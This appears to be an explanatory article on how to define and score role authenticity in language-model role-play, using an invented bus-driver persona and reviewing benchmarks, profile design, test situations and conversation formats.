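# Role authenticity in language-model role-play: what it means and how to score it

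## What it means for a played role to be authentic

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play a role. A user or developer describes a person, such as a detective from a novel, a patient with chest pain or a customer who wants a refund, and the model writes what that person would say. Role authenticity is how true the performance is to the facts of that person's life, their way of speaking and their reactions to events.

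The worked example throughout is Marta, a bus driver. Every detail and figure about her is invented. She is 58, widowed, has driven the number 9 route for 24 years and has a grown daughter called Lena. She talks in short, dry sentences and dislikes fuss. In a test, her depot manager phones to say that the route will close and her job will end at the end of the month. The model, playing Marta, replies: "Thank you for informing me of this decision. After twenty-four years on the number 9, I understand that change can be challenging. I'm excited to explore what comes next, and I know my daughter Lena will be supportive!"

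The facts are all correct, but the reply reads like a customer-service email. It is also hard to believe that a woman who has just lost her livelihood would thank the messenger and look forward to the change. "Twenty-four years. And you tell me over the phone" contains only one fact but sounds far more like her.

The *role-playing model* is the language model whose performance is scored. The *persona* is the person or character it plays, here Marta. The *profile* is the written description of the persona given to the model and usually to the grader. A *rubric* is the written criteria and scale for scoring, and a *grader* applies it. The grader may be a person (a human rater) or another language model (a model grader).

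### Facts, voice and reaction

Role authenticity has three components. *Persona facts* are the persona's biography, their relationships, and what they can and cannot know. *Expression style* is how they speak, including vocabulary, sentence length, register, hedging and verbal habits. *Reactions* are what they feel, say, decide or do when something happens to them.

The role authenticity criterion comes from *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model built at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The model plays customers so that developers can train and test sales and service agents on it. The paper's role authenticity score covers the consistency of basic information, the authenticity of personality and expression, and "the realism of reactions in various life scenarios".

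Three of their case studies show the components separating in practice. In each, five models play the same persona while a caller tries to mislead them:

- A nurse has worked for 25 years at Xi'an's Second Hospital. The caller "confirms" 26 years at the First. Four of the five models corrected both errors; the other missed the wrong hospital.
- A courier with a smashed phone hears a repair quote of 400 yuan, padded with "mandatory" extras and a "free" screen protector that costs 40. Two models objected.
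- A young e-commerce worker hears that a 999-yuan service costs 99 yuan until midnight, with two places left. Only the researchers' own model balked.

So models that could defend a persona's biography often could not react as the persona should. The researchers picked these cases, and their own model passed all three, so the counts illustrate the problem but do not measure it. The verdict on the e-commerce worker is also debatable. Her profile describes her as impulsive under time pressure but adds that she first checks for pitfalls, which supports the researchers' verdict. Yet DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that failed, described the pitch as too obvious in its reasoning but took the offer because 99 yuan was little to lose, which is how many real people shop.

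An overall score can hide weak reactions. Gemini-2.5-Flash fell for both sales pitches, yet it scored 92.00 for role authenticity across 120 ordinary conversations, where the best model scored 95.21.

Other rubrics also separate the components, under different names. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) has separate lines for character knowledge, persona behaviour, character voice and emotional response. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) distinguishes profile fidelity (an ordinary farmer should not know advanced magical theory) from speaking style fidelity (the character should not slip into sounding like a generic AI assistant).

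### Three standards of truth to the person

A grader also needs a standard for judging the performance, and there are three candidates. *Fidelity* is agreement with the profile or source text. *Realism* is resemblance to the behaviour of real people. The third, which we can call *appeal*, is whether the user enjoys the performance or believes in it. A performance can meet any one of these standards and fail another.

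*Who's Asking?* (Kaur, Ayad and colleagues, 2025) found fidelity without realism in generated questions that patients, caregivers and practitioners might ask a chatbot about recovery from opioid addiction. With fairly simple prompts, about 99% of the questions reflected the assigned role's perspective, but only 27% to 67%, depending on the prompt, passed as human-written. Between 18% and 72% stated the role outright, with phrases such as "I am a patient". The researchers' fuller method, which drew on summaries of real forum posts, raised the human-like share to 93%. A model grader made these judgements, and its accuracy against human annotators ranged from 70% to 90%.

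A reply can be realistic without being faithful to the character. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) asked several models to talk about Beethoven's parents in his voice. One small model, Alpaca 7B, answered that his father had always encouraged him to pursue his musical dreams. Many musicians might say this, but according to the biography used in the study, Beethoven's father taught him harshly. A grader without the profile would have no reason to object, and Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, cite evidence that model graders can reward fluent replies even when they break character.

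A model can also play a role more faithfully without being more engaging. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) had people chat with models and then guess which of two profiles the model had been playing. Giving their best model its profile raised correct guesses from 59% to 81%, but its engagement rating fell from 3.88 to 3.50 on a five-point scale. With 100 conversations per version, that drop is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A second pair of models showed a similar gain in recognition and almost no change in engagement (3.18 to 3.13). These results suggest that fidelity did not make the models more engaging and may have made them less so.

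A model's training as an assistant can make a role harder to play authentically. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that plays the user's enemy and does it less convincingly the more helpful it is.

Which standard applies depends partly on the component. Persona facts are mostly a matter of fidelity, because the profile settles them. Reactions require a judgment about realism, since no profile lists everything that might happen to a person. If Marta's profile doesn't cover losing her job, the grader has to consider what someone like her would plausibly do. The *UserLM-R1* definition similarly uses "consistency" for the facts and "realism" for the reactions.

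Realism in turn depends on the setting. The opioid study used real questions that people had written for many readers on Reddit, and only 59% of them counted as plausible questions to a chatbot.

### What the common names cover

Researchers rarely use the words fidelity, realism and appeal in this way when naming their scores. The closest match is *CharacterGLM* (2023), which scores consistency with the profile, human-likeness and engagement separately. Elsewhere the same name can refer to different things, and the meaning of "believability" varies most. Shao and colleagues use it for the average of five scores that mostly concern fidelity. *CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for human-likeness plus engagement, and puts agreement with the profile under a separate heading. Kaur and colleagues include both human-likeness and faithfulness to the role in it.

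"Human-likeness" varies less in meaning, but papers place it in different categories. The benchmark CharacterEval includes it in "role-playing attractiveness", according to the breakdown in *CPO* (2025). *AdaMARP* (2026) counts it towards character consistency, and *PersonaArena* (2026) puts it under emotional expressiveness.

| Name | Where | What it covers | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Zhang and colleagues (2018) | No contradictions, such as owning a dog and then having no pets | Part of fidelity |
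| Consistency | *CharacterGLM* | Match with the attributes and behaviour in the profile | Fidelity |
| Character fidelity | *PersonaArena* | Accuracy of knowledge and behaviour | Fidelity |
| Character consistency | *AdaMARP* | Profile, style and motives, plus human-like language | Fidelity and realism |
| Believability | Shao and colleagues | Memory, values, personality, avoidance of out-of-character knowledge, stability | Mostly fidelity |
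| Believability | Zhou and colleagues | Human-likeness and engagement | Realism and appeal |
| Believability | Kaur and colleagues | Human-likeness, plausibility, role faithfulness, preserved content | Realism and fidelity |

The 2018 sense of consistency requires only that a character not contradict herself. If Marta is not a dentist but claims to be one in every reply, the role-play is consistent in this sense but gets her job wrong.

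### How the measures developed

The models in the early studies are long out of date, but the studies' designs are still in use. For a 2018 experiment, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called PersonaChat. Paid online workers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each ("I am a vegetarian. I like swimming."), and pairs of workers then chatted in character, producing 10,907 dialogues. Profiles this short give a grader little to check beyond a few facts.

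By 2023, the personas had become specific characters with long histories. Shao and colleagues trained a separate small model for each of nine figures, including Cleopatra, Socrates and Lord Voldemort, on scenes reconstructed from their lives. They interviewed the models with 1,307 questions and follow-up topics, and had GPT-3.5 grade the answers on a seven-point scale. Their "personality" dimension covers speaking style, emotions and reactions together, so Marta's reply to her manager would get a single low score that doesn't show which of these failed.

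Later benchmarks measure many dimensions. CharacterEval, as Wang and colleagues describe it, applies 13 metrics to 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts, while InCharacter tests 32 characters with 14 psychological questionnaires. CharacterBench covers 3,956 characters and 11 dimensions. Because most traits do not show in most replies, it uses questions written to draw out the trait being tested. Wang and colleagues see an overall shift from judging language quality towards judging personality and behaviour.

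As a result, measures vary widely. In *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA* (role-playing agent) *Evaluation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) retrieved 1,676 papers from 2021 to 2024 and reviewed the 122 that met their criteria. They sorted the measures into seven categories: performance; psychological; external alignment; internal consistency; social and decision-making; content and textual; and bias, fairness and ethics. Internal consistency, the match between an agent's assigned traits and its behaviour, is close to fidelity. External alignment, the match with outside truth or human behaviour, is closer to realism, though it also includes checks for invented facts.

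The survey advises choosing measures according to the persona's attributes and the task, because no single metric suits every use. This advice is convincing, but the specific recommendations are weaker. For each attribute and task, they mostly consist of the three categories that earlier papers used most often, which is a reasonable starting point but doesn't show that a measure works.

### Who needs the score

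Makers of character chatbots and games need appeal above all, and they need fidelity because lapses spoil the experience. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) studied posts by users of the chatbot service Character.AI. The most common expectation about communication was that the bot maintain the conversation's context, without factual inconsistencies, memory loss or illogical replies. It appeared in 5,166 posts, 23.10% of the total. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes a test that deducts points for specific failures, such as breaks in character and errors of logic, on the grounds that failures can be detected objectively while good role-play is a matter of taste. The company reports that the resulting scores correlate strongly with how much people use the product. This is compatible with the PersonaChat result, since users may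 dislike an inconsistent character without enjoying one that keeps bringing up its profile.

Trainers who use simulated patients need realism, most of all in the patients' reactions. Students learn little about frightened or evasive patients by practising on one who calmly lists every symptom. Trainers also need fidelity to the case, or a student may reach the wrong diagnosis through no fault of their own. Appeal hardly matters, since a realistic patient may be tiresome. Medical schools already have rating scales for the actors who play patients. General tests of human-likeness are a poor substitute for these scales because, as *Deep Persona* (2026) points out, they mostly judge isolated responses rather than a structured persona in a live exchange.

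Developers who test products on simulated users also need realism, because a bad performance leads them to a wrong conclusion about the product. A simulated customer who gives in at the first refusal makes a sales agent look better than it is. When Kaur and colleagues put their simulated questions to five models, patients and caregivers received answers with 17% more support and 19% less knowledge content than practitioners did. A developer whose simulated patients all wrote like doctors would have missed this difference.

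## Writing the character profile and choosing test situations

The role-playing model works from the profile, and the grader uses it as an answer key. If the profile describes Marta only as "a bus driver with a dry sense of humour", a grader cannot mark the model down for giving her a university degree or a living husband. Where the profile is vague, graders have to skip the detail or guess, and two graders may guess differently.

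Telling a grader which part of the key a question is about also helps. In CharacterBench, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies with and without seeing the fragment of the profile or conversation that the question was about. When GPT-4 saw the fragment, the average correlation between its scores and human scores rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in Chinese and from 0.41 to 0.46 in English.

### Whom the model should play

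*Guess What I am Thinking* (2025) compares several ways to build a profile of a character from a book. The shortest profile is a name and a Wikipedia introduction of about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another adds three relevant passages of 1,000 tokens each. The longest uses everything told from the character's point of view before the test scene. This averages 85,000 tokens, far more than a human rater could keep in mind.

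Basing the profile on a real person allows the most direct check on realism, but Peng and Chen (2026) point out in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* that good data on little-known people is hard to collect. A profile of a private individual also requires that person's consent.

With an invented character, the tester decides every fact, and the model cannot have read about the person before. However, inventing a varied cast is difficult. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) first asked a language model for characters, but the model kept producing the same ones. The paper then used a program to generate the basic attributes, and GPT-4o turned these into 3,125 descriptions. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had a model write stories about invented characters and then summarised the stories into profiles,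 so that each character had a history.

### The problem of famous characters

A model's training data probably includes *Harry Potter*, along with a great deal of commentary and fan fiction. The model can therefore play Draco Malfoy well without using most of his profile, so a high score for Malfoy may not predict how well it will play Marta.

Peng and Chen tested this by replacing the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt, then restoring the name in the model's reply before grading. They used the benchmarks CharacterEval, which has 8,032 questions in Chinese, and RoleAgentBench, which has 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts.

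Without the character's name, GPT-4o's average for character consistency on CharacterEval's five-point scale fell from 2.884 to 2.792. Its largest drop was for behaviour that fits the persona, from 2.839 to 2.607. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average fell from 3.251 to 3.229, which could be chance, and Llama 3.1 405B's did not fall (2.907 to 2.913). On RoleAgentBench, a model grader preferred replies written with the name more often than those written without it. Peng and Chen conclude that names give models hidden help, but on CharacterEval the evidence is firm for only one of the three models, GPT-4o.

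Their method removes only the character's own name, so it may understate the effect. A nameless Harry Potter still has friends called Ron and Hermione. In one of their examples, the nameless Malfoy is asked about a flying lesson and mentions Longbottom's Remembrall and the roof, neither of which is in the question. These details may have come from his profile, but anyone who knows the books would recognise him.

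Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *FURINA*, found larger differences. They compared ten established characters with ten that language models had invented for the test. Half of each group were Chinese and half English. GPT-4.1 compared each reply with one it had written itself in the same role, and a model's score is the percentage of available points it won. All 12 models in the comparison did better with established characters, in both languages. The gap ranged from 0.04 points for Qwen3-8B to 19.02 for DeepSeek-R1 (45.46 against 26.44), both in English. It usually widened when a model reasoned before replying. For Qwen3-235B in English, it grew from 3.47 to 12.43 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons relies more on what it already knows about a character and less on the details in the prompt.

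Memory alone may not explain this gap, because the two groups contain different characters, with only five per group in each language, and the invented ones may be harder to play. GPT-4.1's training data also covers the famous characters, which helps its own replies. Any part of the gap that does come from memory therefore shows how much more the other models benefit from it than GPT-4.1 does.

Jun and colleagues controlled for profile quality and found almost no difference in scores between known and invented characters. Their profiles of 109 known and 102 invented characters used the same 28 fields and averaged 622 and 551 words, respectively. In single-turn interviews, known characters scored at most 0.07 points higher, with averages of about 4.6. In longer group scenes, invented characters scored slightly higher, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five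 models. They caution that a character's fame may matter more when profiles contain little detail.

That caution may explain why the studies disagree, since a model given 600 words about a character has fewer gaps to fill from memory. None of the three studies varied profile length, so this is a guess. An invented character is still the safer choice for predicting how a model will play unfamiliar people. If the product needs a famous character, the tester can change something in the profile and check whether the performance changes with it. Zhou and colleagues did this by replacing the habits in a character's profile with one of 130 behavioural descriptions they had written themselves.

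In the study by Jun and colleagues, a character's morals affected scores far more than fame did. Immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower than moral ones in interviews and 5.9 to 9.2 points lower in group scenes, where most averages lay between 20 and 45. Rewriting moral characters as immoral ones lowered group-scene scores by about 20 points in the two models tested. Training on human preferences, which favours kind and helpful replies, seems to be part of the cause. In the one model family where the researchers compared versions before and after this training, the gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 to 7.63 points. A test with only pleasant characters will therefore overstate how well most models role-play.

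### From adjectives to behaviour

"Distrusts officials" could describe a woman who shouts at traffic wardens or one who quietly keeps every letter from the council. Describing concrete behaviour removes much of this ambiguity and may also improve the role-play. Jun and colleagues cite earlier work in which behavioural guidelines led to better role-play than descriptive sketches.

The *FURINA* profile of Harry Potter's Aunt Marge is a good example to follow because it includes her habit of criticising people in the language of dog breeding, with words such as "underbred". A grader can check a reply for that habit much more easily than for a trait like "domineering". *Speech-DRAME* (2025), which tests spoken role-play, bans contradictions and guessing words such as "maybe" and "might" from its profiles. The ban is worth copying, because a grader can't mark any reply about religion wrong if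 Marta "might be religious".

Personality labels are less useful to a grader, because a label such as "INTJ" gives the grader almost nothing to check. They may still help some models play the role. Peng and Chen added a four-letter Myers-Briggs personality type, with definitions, to their nameless profiles. When the type came from the model's own in-character answers to a questionnaire, GPT-4o's score for character consistency rose from 2.801 to 2.975. Gemini's rose only from 3.254 to 3.282, and Llama's fell from 2.898 to 2.887.

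Sample utterances show how a character sounds better than any description does. The template in the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) ties each one to a specific situation, with an optional gesture. The model may repeat the samples, and the grader may reward the copying. It is best to leave a few samples out of the model's copy of the profile and to avoid testing the situations used in the remaining samples.

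### Dates and the limits of knowledge

A profile needs a date, or a point in the story, because what a person knows changes over time. *Staying In Character* (2026) tests this with 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels, each fixed to a moment in the plot. The character could know the answer by then in 2,442 of them. In the other 1,944, the correct choice is "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge".

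Models often recognise a limit on what a character could know and then ignore it. *CHARM* (2026) therefore tests the two steps separately. In one example, a model playing Shakespeare is asked first whether he could know about Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of *The Queen's Gambit*, and then for a fact about her. A model can correctly answer that he could not and still supply the fact.

The wording of the limit matters too. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, put the forbidden fact in the prompt. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where a mirror is hidden, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, so that Zhang can subtract lucky guesses. When the prompt only listed the languages the character knew, 11 open-weight (downloadable) models revealed the secret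 67 percentage points more often than guessing would predict. Adding a sentence that said the character did not speak the language cut this by 33 points. When asked, most of the models could correctly state what the character had understood.

In a second set of scenes, the average leak was 61 points. It fell to zero when Zhang replaced the hidden event with only what the character could observe. Five of the six proprietary models in the study rarely leaked, but a tester does not know in advance which kind of model will play the role. The profile should therefore state important limits explicitly, and the model's copy should leave out any secret the persona does not know. The grader's copy can include it.

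Layout can also affect results. Jun and colleagues found little difference in overall quality between profiles presented as labelled fields and as continuous prose. But in Zhang's tests of hidden speech, Gemma-4-31B went from no leak to a leak of 62 points when only the layout of the scene information changed. In a comparison, every model should receive the same layout, and repeating the test with a second layout is a useful check.

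### Marta's profile

This is the model's copy of Marta's profile, invented like everything else about her.

1. It is Tuesday 3 March 2026. Marta is 58 and lives alone in Sheffield.
2. Her husband, Ray, died in 2019. Their daughter, Lena, is 31 and lives in Leeds.
3. She left school at 16. She has driven the number 9 bus for 24 years and works the night shift.
4. She means to keep driving until she gets her pension at 67.
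5. She does not use email. Lena does anything that has to be done online.
6. She knows her route and her regular passengers. She knows nothing about the company's plans until a manager announces them.
7. She speaks in short, plain sentences, jokes with a straight face and seldom explains herself.
8. She distrusts officials. When managers changed the rota in 2023, she refused to sign until she had it on paper and had read it at home.
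9. She dislikes fuss. When Ray died, she took a week off and told the depot not to send flowers.
10. To a passenger who complains that the bus is late: "It's here now." To Lena, who offers to take her to Spain: "What's wrong with the garden?"

Lines 8 and 9 each back up a general trait with something Marta did. Line 7 is still vague, and a tester could make it more precise with measurable rates, such as the average number of words per sentence. Line 4 covers motivations, which a draft made up of biography and temperament would have left out. Jun and colleagues include motivations among the headings for their 28 fields, along with personal attributes, personality traits, relationships and abilities. A woman who planned to work for nine more years will take the loss of her job differently from one who was about to retire.

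The grader's copy has one extra line: the company will close the number 9 at the end of March. Marta doesn't know this yet.

### Why ordinary questions are not enough

Suppose the model is playing Marta, a bus driver. A passenger asks, "Is this the number 9?" and the model replies, "It is." The reply is fine, but almost any bus driver could give it, so a grader would learn very little about the model from a hundred exchanges like this.

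CharacterBench's targeted questions are meant to solve this problem. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a user remarks, "You must have sacrificed a lot," and the character answers that it was all worth it. The reply reveals one opinion and nothing else about the profile. They call a dimension *sparse* if most replies give no evidence about it, and *dense* if every reply gives some. Of their 11 dimensions, seven are sparse: memory of the conversation, factual accuracy, limits of knowledge, attributes, behaviour, control of one's own emotions, and response to the user's emotions. The four dense ones are two measures of morality, human-likeness and engagement.

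For each sparse dimension, the researchers or a language model picked a target from the profile or the earlier conversation and wrote a question to draw it out. For example, the user tests the limits of a 17th-century English character's knowledge by asking whether the character is familiar with computers, and the character fails by answering "Of course." To test memory, the user asks about something mentioned earlier in the chat. Each question also had to fit the user's tone and the conversation so far. For human-likeness and engagement, the researchers used the next line from the original dialogue, because any reply can show these qualities. For morality, they wrote provocative messages.

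CharacterBench has 22,859 samples, with an average of about 11 turns of conversation. Two people scored each reply, and a third joined them when they disagreed. To check the benchmark, ten people chatted with ten models in Chinese and rated them. The benchmark's ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.73, compared with 0.38 for SocialBench, a multiple-choice test, and 0.21 for CharacterEval. The targeted questions may explain only part of this advantage, because CharacterBench also has more varied characters and a grader trained on its own human scores.

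In *FURINA*, Wu and colleagues instead let a group conversation run and had GPT-4.1 choose the one quality that each reply could best show. Its choice matched human labels for 89% of 1,000 samples. This method keeps the conversation more natural, but the test prompt gives the model a response strategy for the chosen quality. A good score therefore shows that the model can display the quality when prompted, but it might not do so unprompted.

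### Three test situations for Marta

Each situation below covers one component, but a real test needs several per component. For example, *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* has, per character, three each for emotional understanding, decisions and morals, and up to fourteen for consistency.

*Persona facts.* A new colleague is organising a leaving party for another driver, Dave. "What's your email? I'll send you the invitation. Bring your husband! And who's getting Dave's route?" The colleague assumes that Marta uses email and that Ray is alive, then asks something she can't know. This tests whether the model keeps to the profile when a friendly person gets it wrong. Marta might well reply "Stick it on the noticeboard" and ignore the rest, which is in character but leaves the other two points untested, so the colleague needs a follow-up, such as "So that's two of you?" The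 colleague's instructions should not mention Ray's death. Wu and colleagues handle this by marking each part of a profile as public or private, so that other characters see only the public parts.

*Expression style.* At one in the morning, a talkative passenger asks, "What's it like, driving at night?" The profile leaves the content of the answer mostly open, so the grader can concentrate on how Marta puts it. The question also tests terseness because it invites a long reply. "Quiet. Then the pubs shut" would fit line 7. A balanced paragraph on the challenges and rewards of night work would show that the model has returned to its usual assistant voice.

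*Reactions.* In this version of the depot manager's call about the closure of the number 9, he also asks Marta to agree to the terms immediately, over the phone. He never mentions trust or officials, so the model gets no hint about the trait under test. Its reply should show whether it can infer Marta's reaction from lines 4, 8 and 9. Several reactions would be believable, so the tester should write down the acceptable range before reading any replies. Marta could demand a letter, make a bitter joke or hang up, but she would not agree to anything before reading it at home.

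## Running the conversation: fixed scripts, live partners and length

Once Marta's test situations are ready, the tester has to decide who supplies the depot manager's lines, who supplies Marta's earlier lines and how long the call lasts. Each choice can change a model's score, even if the profile, situation and rubric stay the same.

There are four common formats. In the simplest, the model answers a *single question* with no conversation before it. In a *fixed dialogue*, the model reads a conversation in which someone else wrote Marta's earlier lines, then writes her next one. With *pre-written user turns*, the manager's lines are fixed but the model writes all of Marta's. In *free conversation*, a simulated partner (a second model playing the manager) responds to whatever Marta says. Below, a *round* means one message from each side.

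| Format | Same for every model | Cost | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | Everything before the reply | One reply per question | No evidence about later behaviour |
| Fixed dialogue | Everything before the reply | One reply per test, plus the dialogue | Someone else's lines guide the model |
| Pre-written user turns | The user's lines | One reply per round | The user cannot react to the character |
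| Free conversation | The character, the situation and the partner's instructions | Two replies per round, plus repeat runs | The partner's behaviour affects the score |

### When someone else writes the character's lines

A fixed dialogue lets a tester set up a precise moment in the middle of a conversation, which is why CharacterBench uses one for its targeted questions. But the earlier lines also serve as examples, so if someone has already written ten good lines for Marta, the model can copy their style.

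*Beyond Borrowed Histories*, the paper behind the PALATE benchmark, tests how the quality of a character's earlier lines affects the next line a model writes. The researchers took five real role-play conversations of more than 20 rounds and rewrote the character's lines in two ways, keeping the user's lines and the plot unchanged. One version was specific, natural and close to the persona, while the other was generic and repetitive. Four models then wrote the character's next line at 20 points in each conversation, and a model grader scored the results on a five-point scale. Compared with a set of reference replies to the original conversations, the models scored about 0.21 higher after the good lines and 0.13 lower after the poor ones.

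The four models did not continue the original conversations themselves, so those two figures partly reflect how the models compare with the writer of the reference replies. The gap between the two rewritten versions is safer evidence. The average score was 4.64 after good lines and 4.30 after poor ones. The gap was 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 0.10 for GPT-5.1. The ranking hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but they were only 0.01 apart after the poor lines.

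The researchers tested whether the good history had raised scores only by impressing the grader. They kept the replies the same and swapped the histories that the grader saw. Replies written after the poor history scored 4.30 when shown with that history but only 3.85 when shown with the good one, because they looked worse by contrast. The good history therefore did not make the grader more generous, and the higher scores came from the models writing better replies after reading it.

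Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found an effect of similar size in *RMTBench*. They ran five models through the same user messages twice, once keeping each model's own replies in the conversation and once replacing them with ChatGPT-4o's. Using ChatGPT-4o's replies raised scores by about 4 points out of 100, or 0.2 on a five-point scale. The researchers say that small models benefited most, but their figures only partly support this. Averaged over English and Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.8 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.3, but Qwen2.5-72B gained more than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (5.9 points versus 4.7).

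A fixed dialogue still suits narrow questions, such as whether Marta remembers a name from six lines earlier. It is a poor test of whether a model can keep up her voice, because someone else wrote her earlier lines.

### Pre-written user turns

The main version of RMTBench stores only the user's side of each conversation. It has 80 characters and 8,156 user messages, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted and human inspectors checked. The model being tested answers the messages in order, and the conversation keeps its own replies instead of borrowed ones. Every model gets the same user messages, and a bad early reply can affect later ones, as it would in real use.

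A fixed script works well when the user's next line doesn't depend on the character's answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user is considering Finland, Australia or Egypt for a trip in August, would rather avoid heat and once had a bad time in Melbourne. When the user finally asks for a recommendation, the right answer is Finland, whatever the character said earlier.

The depot manager's call is harder to script. If Marta demands a letter and the manager's next line is "Great, so that's a yes?", he sounds as if he hasn't heard her. If she hangs up, the remaining lines make no sense. The script would run most smoothly if Marta politely went along with everything, but that performance should score badly.

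### A partner who can answer back

Gusev's *PingPong* (2024) is an early example of a simulated partner. One model plays the character, a second (the "interrogator") plays the user, and other models score the conversation. The first version used a single model as both interrogator and grader, but Gusev found three problems with this. The combined model was given the full character description, which real users often haven't seen. It was also an expensive way to produce simple user messages. Finally, the two roles need different settings, because randomness helps an interrogator but not a grader.

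In the second version, the interrogator sees only the situation and the player sees only the character description. Pairing eight characters with eight situations gives 64 conversations, and testing a model cost less than $3. The average score from two graders correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 in both English and Russian. The correlation for staying in character was lower, at 0.46 in English and 0.44 in Russian.

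The interrogator writes new messages on every run, so a model cannot have memorised the test. But no two models face quite the same conversation, and one may get an easier partner than another. Repeating the runs shows how much this affects the scores.

A simulated partner can also imitate a user badly. According to *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, a general-purpose model that plays the user often writes polished, story-like messages, which steer the character. For example, a real depot manager might say "You still there?", while a model playing him might describe the silence on the line.

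PALATE trains a separate simulator for each of five real people by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-35B on that person's messages. The five volunteers chatted with a role-playing model and rated their satisfaction with its replies. They wrote 5,133 messages in total, or about 1,000 each. The simulators learned both what to say and when to end a conversation.

The researchers tested the simulators on conversations kept out of the training data. A judge saw the conversation so far and two possible next messages, one from the person and one from the simulator. It mistook the simulator's message for the human's 56% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The rate was 18% for a model with only a prompt and 24% when a written profile of the user was added. These prompted versions used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.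 But the rate for Qwen without the training was only 0.2%, which leaves little doubt that training helped.

The rate for individual volunteers ranged from 48% to 68%. At 68%, the judge often found the simulator more human than the person, which is also a difference between them.

### Sixteen models and five users

Each of PALATE's five simulators had two conversations with each of 16 models playing each of ten characters, for a total of 1,600. GPT-5.5 then graded a sample of single replies with a general rubric, whole conversations with another, and a sample of single replies with a rubric built for the particular user. The table gives these three scores out of five, along with persona stability, one item from the whole-conversation rubric.

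| Model | Single replies | Whole conversation | Average of five user rubrics | Persona stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.73 | 4.18 | 3.85 | 4.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.57 | 4.32 | 3.83 | 4.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.67 | 4.10 | 3.79 | 4.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.50 | 4.02 | 3.91 | 4.41 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.53 | 3.97 | 3.81 | 4.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.53 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.28 | 3.79 | 3.77 | 4.28 |
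| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66 | 4.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.34 | 3.71 | 3.61 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.28 | 3.42 | 3.75 | 4.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.10 | 3.57 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| Seed 2 Mini | 3.92 | 3.00 | 3.64 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3.76 | 2.84 | 3.60 | 3.67 |
| MiniMax M2-her | 3.30 | 2.80 | 3.25 | 3.55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.39 | 2.67 | 3.18 | 4.38 |
| CoSER-Llama-3.1-70B | 2.86 | 2.23 | 3.11 | 3.09 |

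Several of these models have newer successors, so the pattern matters more than the ranking. GPT-5.4 wrote the best single replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the best whole conversations, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did best on the user rubrics. The five users had four different favourites between them. Qwen3-Max came first for one user and 13th for another. Two models built for role-play, MiniMax M2-her and CoSER, finished in the bottom three overall.

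A test of role authenticity should not rely on the overall scores, because a character can be stable but dull. Grok 4.3 came seventh for persona stability but second to last for whole conversations, partly because it scored 1.71 for moving the plot forward and 1.43 for variety.

The two runs of the experiment ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.959, but changing the grader affected the rankings more. When Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rescored a sample, their rankings for single replies correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.89 and 0.84, but their rankings for whole conversations correlated at only 0.70 and 0.53. Small gaps in the whole-conversation column are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between models.

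To write each user rubric, a model read 50 of a volunteer's rated exchanges and described what that person seemed to like. One rubric favours awkward restraint and slow warmth, another playful repartee. The researchers then took pairs of replies from unused conversations that the volunteer had rated differently, and checked how often the rubric put them in the same order as the volunteer had, with 0.5 being the score expected from guessing.

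| Rubric | Grader sees the user's next message | Grader does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Built for the user | 0.613 | 0.551 |
| Generic | 0.507 | 0.480 |

The generic rubric did no better than chance at predicting which reply a particular user preferred. The personal rubrics did better on average, but their results varied by volunteer. With the next message visible, they scored 0.743 for one volunteer and 0.526 for another, and for a third they did slightly worse than the generic rubric. These results are evidence against using the generic rubric to measure appeal, but not against using it to measure authenticity.

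Five users are enough to show that tastes can differ, but not how much they usually differ or which model most people would prefer. All five chatted with the same model during data collection, so the simulators may react less realistically to other models. No people ranked the 16 models, so the final table has no direct human check.

### Scoring the whole conversation

A free conversation is much less useful as a test if the grader judges each reply in isolation. Suppose Marta answers every remark with a deadpan joke. Each joke may be in character, but by the twentieth she has become one-dimensional, and a grader who scores each reply separately will miss this.

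*DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a character who ends every reply to a distressed user with a question. Each reply seems attentive on its own, but over the whole conversation the character is following a template and ignoring what the user says.

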